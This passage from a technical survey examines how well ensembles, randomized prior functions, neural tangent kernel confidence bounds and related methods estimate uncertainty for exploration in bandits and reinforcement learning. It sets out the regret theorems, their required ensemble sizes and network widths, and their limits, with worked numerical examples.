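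In 2018, Osband and colleagues added a second network, called a prior function, to each ensemble member. Its weights are random and never change. The member's prediction is the sum of the two networks' outputs, and training adjusts only the first network so that the sum fits the data. Where there are data, the first network learns to compensate for the prior function. Elsewhere the prior function still affects the prediction, so the members disagree.

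The justification is a lemma about linear regression with Gaussian noise. In that setting, one can draw a sample from the exact posterior by adding fresh noise to every observation, drawing one set of parameters from the prior, and finding the parameters that best fit the noisy data while staying close to the prior draw.

The simplest case has a single unknown number θ, whose prior has mean 0 and variance 1. The agent has n measurements yᵢ, each with noise of variance 1. A member of the ensemble draws artificial noise zᵢ for each measurement and a value θ̃ from the prior, then minimizes

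Σ (yᵢ + zᵢ − θ)² + (θ̃ − θ)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives

θ = (Σyᵢ + Σzᵢ + θ̃) / (n + 1).

The average of θ across members is Σyᵢ/(n + 1). The numerator of each member's θ contains n + 1 independent draws of variance 1, so the variance of θ is (n + 1)/(n + 1)² = 1/(n + 1). Bayes' rule gives the same mean and variance. If the measurements are 1.3, 0.7 and 1.0, the posterior has mean 0.75 and standard deviation 0.5. A member with noise draws of 0.5, −1.0 and 0.3 and a prior draw of 0.8 has θ = (3 − 0.2 + 0.8)/4 = 0.9.

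If the designer leaves out the prior draw and pulls every member towards zero instead, the variance becomes n/(n + 1)². After 100 measurements this hardly matters, since the spread is 0.0990 instead of 0.0995. After one measurement, the spread is 0.50 when it should be 0.71. With no measurements, the members agree completely, so the spread is 0 when it should be 1.

In the linear case, the prior draw gives the same θ whether it enters as a penalty on the parameters, as above, or as a fixed function added to the output.

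### What the prior achieved in networks

Osband and colleagues tested both versions and an ensemble without a prior on DeepSea grids ranging from 5 × 5 to 60 × 60. Each ensemble had 20 members and trained for up to 500,000 episodes. Each step towards the reward carries a small penalty, so every policy except the best one earns zero or less. On the largest grid, random exploration would take about 10¹⁸ episodes to find the reward.

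Only the version with the added random function scaled to large grids, and its learning time grew roughly as the cube of the grid size. The penalty version did not scale, even though the two are equivalent in the linear case, so the lemma cannot fully explain why the added function works in a network. Osband and colleagues suggest that a penalty on the weights of a large network does little to control its outputs.

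They also modified a standard task in which a cart must swing up a pole and balance it. The agent received a reward only when the pole was upright and the cart was near the centre, and it lost 0.1 for each push. The ensemble with prior functions learned the task, while the other three methods never earned a positive reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with hundreds of steps between rewards, the result depended strongly on the scale of the prior functions. In the lemma this scale follows from the prior variance, but for a network the designer has to find it by trial and error.

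The 2018 paper describes its linear theory as a set of "sanity checks" that do not certify the method in more complex settings. One reason for caution is that the lemma assumes a fixed dataset, whereas in reinforcement learning the ensemble members choose the actions and so influence the data they later train on.

### Small ensembles in linear bandits

This feedback made ensembles hard to analyse even in a linear bandit, where each action is a list of d known features and its mean reward is a weighted sum of them. Thompson sampling draws fresh noise in each round, whereas an ensemble keeps noise that has already affected its earlier actions. A 2017 analysis that Osband and colleagues cited in support of small ensembles contained an error. A correct result from 2022 required at least as many members as rounds, which removes the computational advantage.

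*Ensemble sampling for linear bandits* (Janz, Litvak and Szepesvári, 2023) gave the first useful regret bound. Over T rounds, an ensemble of order d log T members has regret of order (d log T)^(5/2) √T. Each member starts from its own random parameters and fits its own noisy copy of the rewards. In each round, the agent picks a member at random and takes the action for which that member predicts the highest reward.

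The proof does not treat the ensemble as a posterior. It calls a member optimistic if the highest reward it predicts for any action is at least the true highest reward. When the agent follows an optimistic member, the usual argument for optimism applies. The agent may also follow other members, as long as it picks an optimistic one often enough. If p is the probability of picking an optimistic member and b is the distance within which all members stay from the central estimate, then

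regret ≤ (b/p) × (a term of order √(dT log T)).

Janz and colleagues prove that, with high probability, at least one member is optimistic in every round. Their agent also flips the sign of the member's noise at random, so m members provide 2m candidates and p is at least 1/(2m). Since b is proportional to √m times the confidence width, the bound contains m^(3/2), which accounts for most of its poor dependence on d.

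### A tenth of the members

Janz, Akhavan and Szepesvári (2026) show in *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* that with order d log T members, at least a tenth of the ensemble is optimistic in every round. The probability p is then constant, and the regret falls to order d^(3/2) √T, up to logarithmic factors. This matches the known rate for Thompson sampling in linear bandits.

The proof tracks each member's accumulated noise in a fixed direction of the parameter space. This noise behaves like a Brownian motion, a continuous random walk, read at certain times. The agent's actions influence those times, but they are the same for all members, and the walks remain independent. The problem reduces to counting how many independent walks are above a slowly rising boundary. At any one time, nearly half of them are. Most of the proof goes into showing that at least a tenth are above it in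 every round and every direction at once, and this requirement introduces the factor d log T.

The ensemble in this theorem greatly overstates the uncertainty. Without scaling, its members' spread would match that of the exact posterior for the same regression. The algorithm multiplies that spread by 40 and by the width of a standard confidence set for linear regression. With the required settings, the members are more than 350 times as spread out as the posterior. The regret bound still holds because enough members are optimistic.

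The scale of the noise comes from a formula for the error of linear regression, which gives a confidence set that provably contains the true parameters at all times. The ensemble's guarantee therefore depends on a valid confidence set, which the theory of linear models provides.

The same proof would allow a pessimistic agent to bound its costs if the costs are also linear in the features. For every action, at least a tenth of the ensemble members would predict a cost above the true one, so the highest prediction would be a valid upper bound. But with hundreds of thousands of members, that bound would lie more than 100 ordinary confidence widths above the estimate. The agent could get a much tighter bound directly from the regression formula.

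An ensemble can also be too small. Janz and colleagues prove in the 2026 paper that if m is at most d/2, there are linear problems in which, with probability at least one half, regret is at least a quarter of the number of rounds. All members start within a space of at most m dimensions. When any direction is a possible action, every action they choose lies in that space, so they never learn about directions outside it. With ten members, this can happen in a problem with 20 features.

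### Refreshing the noise

*Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles* (Hwang and Oh, 2026) reduces the ensemble to order d log d + d log log T members, with the same regret of order d^(3/2) √T up to logarithms. The algorithm keeps all the observations but redraws the members' noise whenever the accumulated information has more than doubled in some direction. With 30 features, 10,000 rounds and the theorem's settings, it redraws the noise at most 71 times.

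Between two refreshes, the variance in any direction changes by at most a factor of two. The proof therefore only needs to track the noise over a short range of the Brownian clock instead of the whole run, which reduces log T to log log T. If the agent chooses among a fixed number K of actions in each round, a finer refresh rule also gives regret of order d√(T log K), up to logarithms.

In a simulation with 30 features and 10,000 rounds, the new algorithm used 178 members and the older one 553. Their regret was similar, and the new algorithm took 0.180 seconds in total, compared with 0.259 for the older one. These ensemble sizes omit the constants in the theorems. Janz and colleagues' 2026 result requires at least 2,000 d log(T/δ) members, which is about 1.1 million for the older algorithm in this simulation. Even with ten features, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.05, it requires about 244,000. The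 2023 theorem has a smaller constant and would need about 40,000, but its regret bound is weaker.

The constants are probably much larger than necessary, since the small ensembles worked in the simulation. But these theorems provide no guarantee for an ensemble of practical size, even when the reward is exactly linear.

### An ensemble method for finite problems

The theorems for linear bandits do not cover exploration over many steps. In *Quantile of Means*, Cassel and Rosenberg (2026) prove a regret bound for an ensemble method in full reinforcement learning. With S states, A actions and K episodes of H steps, the bound is of order √(H³SAK), up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case, and Goo and Hong's bound for exact posterior sampling has the same order.

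The algorithm minimizes loss instead of maximizing reward, so an optimistic estimate is too low. For each state, action and step, the agent assigns its observations in turn to B batches. It makes one estimate from each batch by dividing the batch's total by its number of observations plus one. It then uses the estimate at the 1/65 quantile, which is near the lowest.

This works because of an old inequality. For any nonnegative quantity, whatever its distribution, an average computed with the slightly larger divisor falls below the true mean with probability at least 1/13. The batches are independent, so if there are enough of them, more than 1/65 of the estimates almost certainly fall below the mean, which makes the chosen quantile optimistic too. Cassel and Rosenberg need B = 26 log(5SAHK/δ) batches for this to hold throughout learning. The agent doesn't need visit counts for an exploration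 bonus, a posterior, or knowledge of how the losses vary.

In the earlier example with 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, 1,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 456 batches, and the agent uses the eighth-lowest estimate. An empty batch gives an estimate of zero, so the agent treats an action as incurring no loss until it has tried that action 449 times in the same state and at the same step. But 1,000 episodes provide an average of only 25 observations per combination of state, action and step, so the agent would learn very little. The regret bound also contains a large term that does not depend on the square root of K. In this example, the bound falls below the largest possible loss only after more than six trillion episodes.

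The theorem therefore mainly concerns what an ensemble can achieve in the long run. It also depends on the batches being separate. If all members get the same data, as in the Atari agent, the averages are identical and their lowest quantile is no more optimistic than their mean. Cassel and Rosenberg leave open whether the method extends to linear models or more general function approximators.

### From linear models to networks

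A network with a million parameters is small, and a million steps is a normal training run. If the linear theorem applied with d and T both equal to a million, its ensemble size of d log T would be about 14 million members, even without the constant of 2,000. Hwang and Oh's formula gives a larger number, about 16 million, because it improves on d log T only when d is below roughly T/log T, or about 72,000. Bootstrapped DQN used 10 heads on Atari, and the DeepSea experiments used 20.

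The problem may be easier than the number of parameters suggests. But even if only the last layer mattered and it had 500 features, d log T would be about 6,900, which is hundreds of times the usual number of heads.

But the theorem does not cover neural networks, whatever the ensemble size. It assumes that the reward is a linear function of known features, whereas a network's features change during training. It also assumes that every member finds its best fit exactly, but gradient descent may stop elsewhere. Most importantly, the algorithm needs a valid confidence width to set the scale of its noise, and no formula gives one for an ordinary network. Janz and colleagues wrote in 2023 that their approach should extend to deep learning through the neural tangent kernel, which describes very wide networks, but they did not prove this.

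The linear proofs suggest why poorly calibrated ensembles sometimes explore well. An agent can make progress if some ensemble members overestimate the best policy's value often enough, even when the ensemble's overall spread is far from correct. But training a neural ensemble does not prevent every member from underestimating that value.

### Shared targets and false optimism

Value learning adds a difficulty absent from bandits, because each estimate is partly trained on other estimates. A common design computes one cautious target from the whole ensemble, such as the mean minus a multiple of the spread, and trains every member towards it. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) studies agents that learn from a fixed dataset and therefore need a lower bound on the value of actions missing from it. It shows that training on a shared cautious target can produce estimates that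 are effectively optimistic.

A straight-line fit shows how this can happen. Suppose each member fits a line through its targets at inputs 0 and 1 and then predicts the value at input 2. The prediction is

2 × (target at 1) − (target at 0).

The target at input 1 is known to be 5. The members' estimates for the target at input 0 are 5 ± 1.5. With a confidence multiplier of 2, the shared pessimistic target at input 0 is 5 − 3 = 2. Every member then predicts 2 × 5 − 2 = 8 at input 2, so their spread is zero and the ensemble's lower bound is also 8. Without pessimism, the mean prediction would have been 5.

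If each member instead keeps its own target, the predictions at input 2 are 5 ± 1.5, and the lower bound is 2. Subtracting the spread once, at the end, gives a cautious estimate. If it is subtracted from the shared targets instead, the members no longer disagree, and lowering the target at 0 raises the fitted line's prediction at 2. Ghasemipour and colleagues recommend separate networks with separate targets, as in the method they propose. This removes one cause of false optimism but does not ensure that the bound covers the true value.

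### Problems that remain with separate targets

Bootstrapped DQN already uses separate targets, but newer experiments have found further problems. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) studies how networks represent uncertainty about values, pass it back through time and use it to choose actions. It introduces an agent, DEVOTE, that addresses a failure at each stage.

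To test representation, they fitted a curve to clusters of points. Both an ordinary ensemble and one with the usual random prior networks underestimated the uncertainty between the clusters. The random networks were almost straight lines over the tested range, so the data on either side largely determined their values between clusters. DEVOTE instead uses random sums of cosine waves, which approximate a Gaussian process and let the designer choose how quickly the functions vary. With this prior, the ensemble's spread grew with distance from the data.

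Passing uncertainty back through time causes a different problem. Let p be a member's fixed prior function and γ the discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight. After a step from (s, a) to (s′, a′) with reward r, the trainable network effectively learns from the reward

r + γp(s′, a′) − p(s, a).

If γ = 0.99, p(s, a) = 2 and p(s′, a′) = −3, the prior adds about −5 to a real reward that may be only 0 or 1. Value learning then spreads this random disturbance to other states. DEVOTE uses one network to learn the ordinary value, another to learn to cancel the prior function, and a third to pass the remaining uncertainty back.

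In a test with a fixed policy on the cart-and-pole task, this made the predicted uncertainty correlate better with the error in the value estimates. It also helped distinguish unfamiliar states from familiar ones. But neither measure would change if every predicted uncertainty were ten times too small, so the test does not establish coverage.

Even a good uncertainty signal helps little if the policy stops responding to it. The uncertain regions keep moving as the agent explores, and a network that has trained for a long time may lose its ability to adapt. In a U-shaped maze, the share of nearly inactive units grew until exploration stalled. Diaz-Bone and colleagues prevented this by periodically moving the exploration networks' weights partway towards new random values.

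DEVOTE explored best after a change that moved it further from posterior sampling. Originally, the remaining difference between the prior function and the network that cancels it could be positive or negative, as in a posterior sample. The final version passes back only the absolute value of that difference, which always makes uncertain actions look better. This fits the linear theory, in which optimism matters more than an accurate posterior.

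DEVOTE matched or outperformed the other agents in all three tests without rewards. It also earned the highest return on two robot simulations in which an easy reward led away from the main goal. Thompson sampling with random prior functions did well in one maze but helped little in the other two tests without rewards. One of these was a 50 × 50 DeepSea grid with a budget of about 10,000 episodes. Osband and colleagues allowed 500,000, so the results do not contradict their 2018 success. Diaz-Bone and colleagues state that they have no theoretical guarantees that DEVOTE's uncertainty is calibrated or that it explores efficiently.

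### Measuring the error on a random problem

*Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White, 2026) takes a different approach to the missing error bars. An agent cannot measure the error of its value estimates because it does not know the true values, but it can invent a problem whose true values it knows and measure how well it has learned them.

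The agent first draws a random value function f, then chooses artificial rewards that make f correct. For a step from (s, a) to (s′, a′), the reward is

f(s, a) − γf(s′, a′).

Suppose f is 4 in room A and 3 in room B, and γ = 0.9. Moving from A to B then earns an artificial reward of 4 − 0.9 × 3 = 1.3. The value of A is 1.3 + 0.9 × 3 = 4, which matches f. A second network learns these values from the artificial rewards. If it currently predicts 2.5 for room A, its error there is 1.5. The agent uses the largest such error across an ensemble as a bonus when it chooses actions in the real problem.

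The bonus is high for actions the agent has never tried, because the second network has not learned their values. Wahab and colleagues prove that a large enough bonus scale makes the initial value of any given state and action exceed a chosen level with high probability. The result applies to one state and action at a time, and only before training starts.

On a 50 × 50 DeepSea grid without rewards, the agent visited all 1,275 reachable states within 10,000 episodes, even with a single random value function. Bootstrapped DQN with prior functions covered grids of size 30 and 35 but not the larger ones. The new method also learned faster on four small control tasks. On six Atari games it consistently outperformed bootstrapped DQN, though other bonus methods sometimes matched or beat it.

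The error on an invented problem can differ greatly from the error on the real one. A network may learn a smooth random function quickly while it is still wrong about a complicated real reward. The bonus would then disappear too early. No theorem guarantees that the bonus shrinks to zero when the policy changes during learning, although it always did in the experiments. Wahab and colleagues note that a term added to a value like this would normally be called a confidence interval, and the sum an upper confidence bound. They avoid both names because it is unclear whether their heuristic produces a valid bound.

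## Confidence bounds for very wide networks

The theorems about linear ensembles do not cover neural networks, because a network's features change during training. The wider the network, the less they change. In the limit of infinite width they stay fixed, so confidence bounds for linear and kernel models apply to the trained network. Under these conditions, a neural network's error bars provably contain the true value.

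### Why a wide network is nearly linear

Consider a toy network with m hidden units and the output

f(x) = (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + vₘwₘ) x / √m,

where every weight starts at random as +1 or −1. Suppose training has to raise the output at x = 1 by 1. Gradient descent spreads this change over all 2m weights, so each one moves by only about 1/(2√m). With 100 units, that is 5% of a weight's size. With a million units, it is 0.05%.

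The gradient of the output with respect to v₁ is w₁x/√m. If w₁ barely moves, this gradient barely changes either. The same holds in deeper networks. Let W₀ be the starting weights, and let g(x) be the list of gradients with respect to every weight at the start of training. Then

f(x; W) ≈ f(x; W₀) + g(x) · (W − W₀).

This is a linear model with features g(x). It can still represent complicated functions of x because g(x) is complicated, but training no longer changes the features.

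The neural tangent kernel, k(x, x′) = g(x) · g(x′), measures how strongly a training step at x changes the output at x′. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) proved that in the infinite-width limit, this kernel no longer depends on the random starting weights and stays constant throughout training.

The kernel has an exact formula for some networks. Salgia, Vakili and Zhao (2022), in *Provably and Practically Efficient Neural Contextual Bandits*, give it for one hidden layer of rectified linear units (ReLU), which output max(0, u). For two inputs of length 1 at an angle φ,

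k = [2(π − φ) cos φ + sin φ] / π.

The kernel is 2 for identical inputs, 1.92 for inputs 10° apart, 0.94 at 60° and 0 for opposite inputs. A Gaussian process with this kernel has a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.41 at every input before there are any data. One noise-free observation reduces the standard deviation to 0 at the observed input, 0.41 at inputs 10° away and 1.25 at inputs 60° away.

Salgia and colleagues turn this into a confidence bound for a trained network of finite width. If h is the true mean reward, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

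|h(x) − f(x)| ≤ βσ(x) + (an error that shrinks as the width grows).

The multiplier β contains a bound S on the norm of h in the kernel's function space, a noise term proportional to √log(1/δ), and small corrections for finite width and unfinished training. The bound holds for one input at a time, but extending it to cover 100,000 inputs at once with δ = 0.05 raises √log(1/δ) only from 1.7 to 3.8.

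The designer has to know S, as with a Gaussian process. The theorem also assumes that the training inputs are independent of the noise in the rewards. An agent violates this assumption when it repeats an action because noise raised its reward.

### NeuralUCB

Zhou, Li and Gu (2020), in *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration*, allow the agent's choices to depend on earlier rewards. Their algorithm, NeuralUCB, solves contextual bandit problems. In each round it sees K actions, each described by a list of d features, and picks the one with the highest value of

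f(x) + γ √( g(x)ᵀ Z⁻¹ g(x) / m ).

Here γ is the confidence multiplier and the square root is the spread. The matrix Z starts as λ times the identity, and each chosen action adds its g gᵀ/m. With a single feature that always equals 1, the spread after n rounds would be 1/√(λ + n), so it shrinks at the same rate as a count-based interval. With many features, the spread is large for actions whose gradients point in directions that past actions did not cover.

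A linear bandit's regret depends on its number of features, but a network has one gradient feature per weight, which is far too many for a useful bound. Zhou and colleagues replace this number with an effective dimension,

d̃ = log det(I + H/λ) / log(1 + TK/λ),

where H contains the kernel values for every pair of the TK inputs that appear in T rounds. Suppose there are 10,000 rounds with 10 actions each, λ = 1, and every input has a kernel value of 1 with itself. If the inputs are all nearly the same, d̃ is about 1. If no input provides any information about another, d̃ is about 6,000.

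NeuralUCB's regret is of order d̃√T, up to logarithmic factors, if the network is wide enough and h has a bounded norm. For T = 10,000 rounds, this is on the order of 100 when d̃ = 1 and 600,000 when d̃ = 6,000. But an agent whose rewards lie between 0 and 1 cannot lose more than 10,000 over those rounds.

Zhou and colleagues state that they assume only a bounded reward function, but their algorithm needs a number S of at least √(2hᵀH⁻¹h), where h now stands for the list of true rewards at all TK inputs. For an arbitrary bounded reward, S may have to grow like √T, and the regret bound then grows at least as fast as T. S can stay constant if the reward function has a finite norm in the kernel's space, the same smoothness assumption that Gaussian processes need.

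The theorem also requires H to be invertible, which rules out two inputs that point in the same direction. This condition fails if the same action appears twice with the same features, though Zhou and colleagues call it mild. Inputs that point in nearly the same direction increase the required width, which is proportional to 1/λ₀⁴, where λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of H. Under the two-layer kernel above, moving two inputs from 10° apart to 1° apart reduces λ₀ by a factor of about 14, which multiplies the required width by about 40,000. A robot that observes its state many times per second will produce many such pairs.

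### Bounds that grow faster than the number of rounds

The regret bound is useful only if the effective dimension grows slowly. Up to logarithmic factors, the effective dimension equals the information gain Γ, which is the most information that T observations can provide about the reward function. For the smooth kernel in H-UCRL's analysis, Γ grows like a power of log T. ReLU networks have a much rougher kernel, and the best known upper bound on their information gain is of order T^((d−1)/d).

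Inserting this into NeuralUCB's bound gives T^(3/2 − 1/d), which is no better than T when the inputs have two or more features. With 20 features and 10,000 rounds, it is about 630,000 before constants. Deb, Zuo and colleagues (2023) confirmed this weakness of the analysis in *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression* by constructing inputs and a reward function for which the bounds for both NeuralUCB and its posterior-sampling counterpart, NeuralTS, grow at least in proportion to T. The agents' actual regret may be much lower, but the theorems do not show this.

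*Neural Contextual Bandits without Regret* (Kassraie and Krause, 2021, revised 2022) repairs the bound. Part of the problem is that the agent's choices depend on earlier noise. NeuralUCB widens its intervals by a factor of about √Γ to keep them valid despite this dependence. Kassraie and Krause avoid this factor with a modified algorithm, SupNeuralUCB, which adapts a method for linear bandits. It sorts the rounds into about log T lists according to how uncertain the chosen action was, and makes a separate estimate from each list. This uncertainty depends on the inputs and not on the rewards, so the rewards in a list do not influence which inputs enter it. The agent works through the lists from most to least uncertain and drops actions that are clearly not the best.

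This reduces the regret from order Γ√T to order √(ΓT), or T^(1 − 1/(2d)) for ReLU networks. The average regret per round therefore goes to zero, but slowly. With 20 features, the exponent is 0.975, and the agent needs about a trillion (2⁴⁰) times as many rounds to halve the bound on its average regret.

Salgia and colleagues obtain faster rates for smoother networks, whose units output max(0, u)ˢ for a power s above 1. With 20 features and s = 5, the exponent falls to 0.84, and it approaches ½ as s grows. But a smoother network has a smaller function space, so the reward must be smoother for the theorem to apply. They also note that "Sup"-type algorithms explore too much in practice. Their algorithm, NeuralGCB, uses both upper and lower confidence bounds to decide when to explore, and it outperformed NeuralUCB, NeuralTS and SupNeuralUCB in their experiments.

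Deb and colleagues avoid both the effective dimension and the confidence set. Their agent finds the action with the highest predicted reward and gives every other action a probability of 1/(K + c × gap), where the gap is how far that action's prediction falls below the highest. The best action gets the remaining probability. With c = 20 and predictions of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, the probabilities are 72%, 20% and 8%. The regret is of order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors, again for sufficiently wide networks. This is a better guarantee than NeuralUCB's, but it doesn't help an agent with a safety limit, because the algorithm produces no interval for a pessimistic test and gives every action some chance in every round.

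### The required width

All these theorems need the network to stay close to its linear approximation, and the width that ensures this grows quickly with the number of rounds. The most modest requirement comes from Neural-LinUCB, which Xu, Wen and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration*. Like NeuralLinear in the Showdown experiments, it measures uncertainty only in a linear model on top of the last hidden layer. The proof accounts for errors in the features with a separate term, so the regret is of order

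√T + E × T/m^(1/6),

where E measures how far the network's predictions are from the true rewards. If E stays bounded, a width of m = T³ makes the second term √T too. For 10,000 rounds, that is a width of 10¹², and a single weight matrix between two hidden layers would have 10²⁴ entries.

The experiments used a width of 2,000 for 15,000 rounds, which makes the second term about 4,200 × E before constants, or 28% of the maximum possible regret if E is 1. The theorem also requires a step size below about 10⁻³⁴ for these settings, ignoring a constant, whereas the experiments used 10⁻⁵. Neural-LinUCB still had lower regret than NeuralUCB on all three datasets. On one of them, it took 783 seconds, compared with 19,028 for NeuralUCB. The comparison somewhat disadvantages NeuralUCB, because Xu and colleagues kept only the diagonal of the matrix Z, as the full matrix required too much computation.

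Newer results still require impractically wide networks. *Neural Logistic Bandits* (2025), which covers yes-or-no rewards, needs a width of order T⁴K⁴. Sun, Wang and Xu (2025), in *Provable Anytime Ensemble Sampling Algorithms in Nonlinear Contextual Bandits*, extend the linear ensemble proofs to neural networks, which Janz and colleagues had expected to be possible. Their regret bound is of order d̃^(3/2)√T, and d̃ does not grow with T for a fixed set of actions, but the theorem needs a width of order T¹³. For NeuralUCB, the formula for γ contains a term that grows like t^(19/6)/m^(1/6), which stays below 1 only if the width m is at least of order T¹⁹.

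| Result | Width, up to constants and logarithms | With 10,000 rounds and 10 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Neural-LinUCB | T³ | 10¹² |
| *Neural Logistic Bandits* | T⁴K⁴ | 10²⁰ |
| Neural ensemble sampling | T¹³ | 10⁵² |
| NeuralUCB, to keep γ small | T¹⁹ | 10⁷⁶ |

These widths are sufficient for the proofs, but much narrower networks may behave almost as well. The experiments do not test this directly, because they measure regret, not the error of the linear approximation. Sun and colleagues ran 10,000 rounds with networks 20 units wide and an ensemble of 10, and got competitive regret. Their theorem requires an ensemble of order K log T, which is about 460 for their 50 actions before constant factors. It also requires the noise added to the rewards to have a standard deviation of at least 1.7 if the effective dimension is at least 1, but the experiments used 0.1.

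Some recent papers assume that results for infinitely wide networks carry over to finite width. *Action-Centered Causal Bandits for Budget-Constrained Promotion Targeting* (2026) assumes bounds on the difference between the trained network and its linear approximation, and states that the width and the length of training must keep these errors small over the whole sequence of choices. Stating these conditions makes clear what remains to be proved. *Neural Bandit Based Optimal LLM Selection for a Pipeline of Subtasks* (2025) gives a confidence bound for a cost predictor based on the language model BERT, provided the network's width is "sufficiently large". It justifies the kernel approximation with a theorem about infinite width, but the standard version of BERT is 768 units wide.

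### What fixed features leave out

A network that stays close to its starting weights loses much of what makes deep learning effective. Zhou and colleagues note that the neural tangent kernel does not seem to capture the full power of neural networks. They describe a variant of NeuralUCB that trains only the linear approximation. It has a comparable regret bound, but they expected it to perform worse than the full network, and it did in their experiments.

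Suppose a robot has 20 sensors and only one affects the reward. A network of ordinary width can learn to ignore the other 19, but an infinitely wide network cannot, because its kernel depends only on the angle between two inputs and treats all 20 sensors alike. If two inputs agree on the relevant sensor but are 90° apart overall, observing the reward at one reduces the infinitely wide network's spread at the other only from 1.41 to 1.40. A network that has learned to ignore the irrelevant sensors may already predict the reward at the second input well.

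For such a network, the kernel's interval is valid but far too wide. Learned features can also be wrong. If a sensor that the network has learned to ignore starts to matter in a part of the environment that the robot has not visited, the network's error there depends on what it learned, and the theory of fixed features does not bound that error. These confidence bounds are therefore least reliable for networks that learn features, which are the networks engineers most want to use.

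### Distillation, ensembles and the exact posterior

The infinite-width limit also allows exact comparisons between uncertainty estimates. Random network distillation, one of the least compute-intensive, trains a predictor network to match the output of a target network with fixed random weights. The predictor learns to match the target on inputs similar to the training data but makes errors elsewhere, and the squared error is the measure of uncertainty.

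Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, prove that at infinite width, this squared error measures the same thing as an ensemble's variance. In this limit, training obeys a linear rule:

final error at x = initial error at x − A × (initial errors at the training inputs).

The coefficients A depend only on the kernel and the inputs. In distillation, the initial error is the difference between the untrained predictor and the target, both of which are random functions. An ensemble member's deviation from the ensemble's average follows the same rule, with the member's random starting function in place of that difference. The difference of two independent random functions has twice the variance of one, so the squared distillation error is on average twice the ensemble variance.

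Practical versions use a predictor with several outputs. With K outputs, half the average squared error has exactly the same distribution as the sample variance of K + 1 separately trained networks, so a single pair of networks can replace an ensemble. However, both quantities measure how unfamiliar an input is and do not depend on the training rewards, so neither changes if the network fits the rewards badly.

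An ordinary trained ensemble is still not a sample from a Bayesian posterior, even at infinite width. The posterior of a Gaussian process uses a single kernel, whereas an ensemble involves two. One describes how the random starting functions vary, and the other, the neural tangent kernel, describes how training at one input affects the rest. For the two-layer ReLU network and a single noise-free observation, the formulas give:

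| Distance from the observed input | Ensemble spread | Bayesian spread | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180° | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 90° | 0.96 | 1.40 | 1.45 |
| 60° | 0.81 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| 10° | 0.17 | 0.41 | 2.36 |

No single multiplier turns one column into the other. Multiplying the ensemble spread by 1.41 would match the posterior far from the data, but the result would be 40% too small at 10°.

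Zanger and colleagues obtain the exact posterior by changing the target in distillation. The functions at initialization have less variance than the neural tangent kernel gives, because they lack the part of the kernel that comes from the hidden layers. The new target supplies this part with a random linear combination of the predictor's initial gradients, excluding those of the last layer. Each output's error is then a draw from the posterior, centred on zero. Adding it to the mean prediction of an ordinary trained network gives a posterior sample, and K outputs provide up to K independent samples.

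This would restore the equality that posterior sampling needs, provided that the network is infinitely wide and the environment is drawn from the prior that the neural tangent kernel defines. The second condition is a strong assumption even in theory, because nobody chooses that kernel for how well it describes a robot or its surroundings.

In a numerical test with 10 training points in three dimensions, the gap between distillation errors and ensemble variances shrank sharply as the networks widened, including at practical widths. This suggests that the equivalence may hold approximately in real networks, at least on such small problems. Zanger and colleagues leave open what happens when networks of finite width learn features. Their proof for several outputs requires outputs that share hidden layers to be statistically independent, which they become at infinite width. Feature learning breaks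 this independence, so the result does not apply to the ten heads of bootstrapped DQN, which share most of their network.

### When valid intervals do not help

Optimism could fail even if a designer had valid confidence intervals for a network that can learn features, because the regret proofs also require the intervals to shrink quickly as the agent explores.

The eluder dimension measures how long this can take. It is defined for a class of functions that might describe the reward. A new action is ε-independent of the actions already tried if two functions in the class nearly agree on all the old actions, with squared differences that sum to at most ε², but differ by more than ε on the new one. The ε-eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some fixed ε′ ≥ ε, every action is ε′-independent of the ones before it. It roughly counts how many times the agent can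 try an action whose reward it can't predict from earlier ones. For linear functions of d features, it is d up to a logarithmic factor, because rewards in d linearly independent directions determine the whole function.

Dong, Yang and Ma (2022), in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for one-layer ReLU networks, it is at least of order ε^(−(d−1)). With 20 features and ε = 0.1, that is 10¹⁹, up to a constant. Their example uses a single unit with the reward

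max(0, θ · a − 0.9),

where the action a and the unknown θ both have length 1. The reward is zero unless a lies within about 26° of θ. In 10 dimensions, this region covers about one part in 12,500 of all possible actions, and in 20 dimensions about one part in 70 million. Until the agent finds it, every observation is zero and rules out only the values of θ near the action it tried.

Dong and colleagues prove that any algorithm for this problem needs on the order of ε^(−(d−2)) tries to find a nearly optimal action, even though the rewards have no noise. This is consistent with the guarantee for NeuralUCB, which depends on the effective dimension and the norm of the reward, because at least one of these must be exponentially large here. Dong and colleagues conclude that the effective dimension is.

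Their next result concerns optimism. The true reward is now linear, θ · a, and an agent that knew this would need only d noiseless observations to find θ. This agent instead uses a two-layer network with d hidden units, which can also represent a linear function plus a narrow peak. For each action, it computes the tightest valid upper bound, which is the highest reward assigned by any function consistent with all observations. The true reward never exceeds this bound.

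The optimistic agent still needs exponentially many tries. A peak could be anywhere the agent has not looked, so it picks an action where a peak would give a high reward, finds only the linear reward, and moves on to the next possible peak. Each try eliminates an exponentially small share of the remaining functions. Better calibration cannot help, because the intervals are already valid at every action and time, and no valid interval for this class of functions could be narrower.

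This seems to conflict with the experiments in which optimistic agents with neural ensembles learned quickly. A likely explanation is that five trained networks represent only a tiny part of the functions the architecture can express. Gradient descent tends to find smooth functions, so their predictions rarely differ enough to suggest a narrow peak in a region without data, and the agent doesn't look for one. The ensemble's intervals are then much narrower than the tightest valid ones. These narrow intervals make exploration practical when the environment is smooth, but they would miss a real peak.

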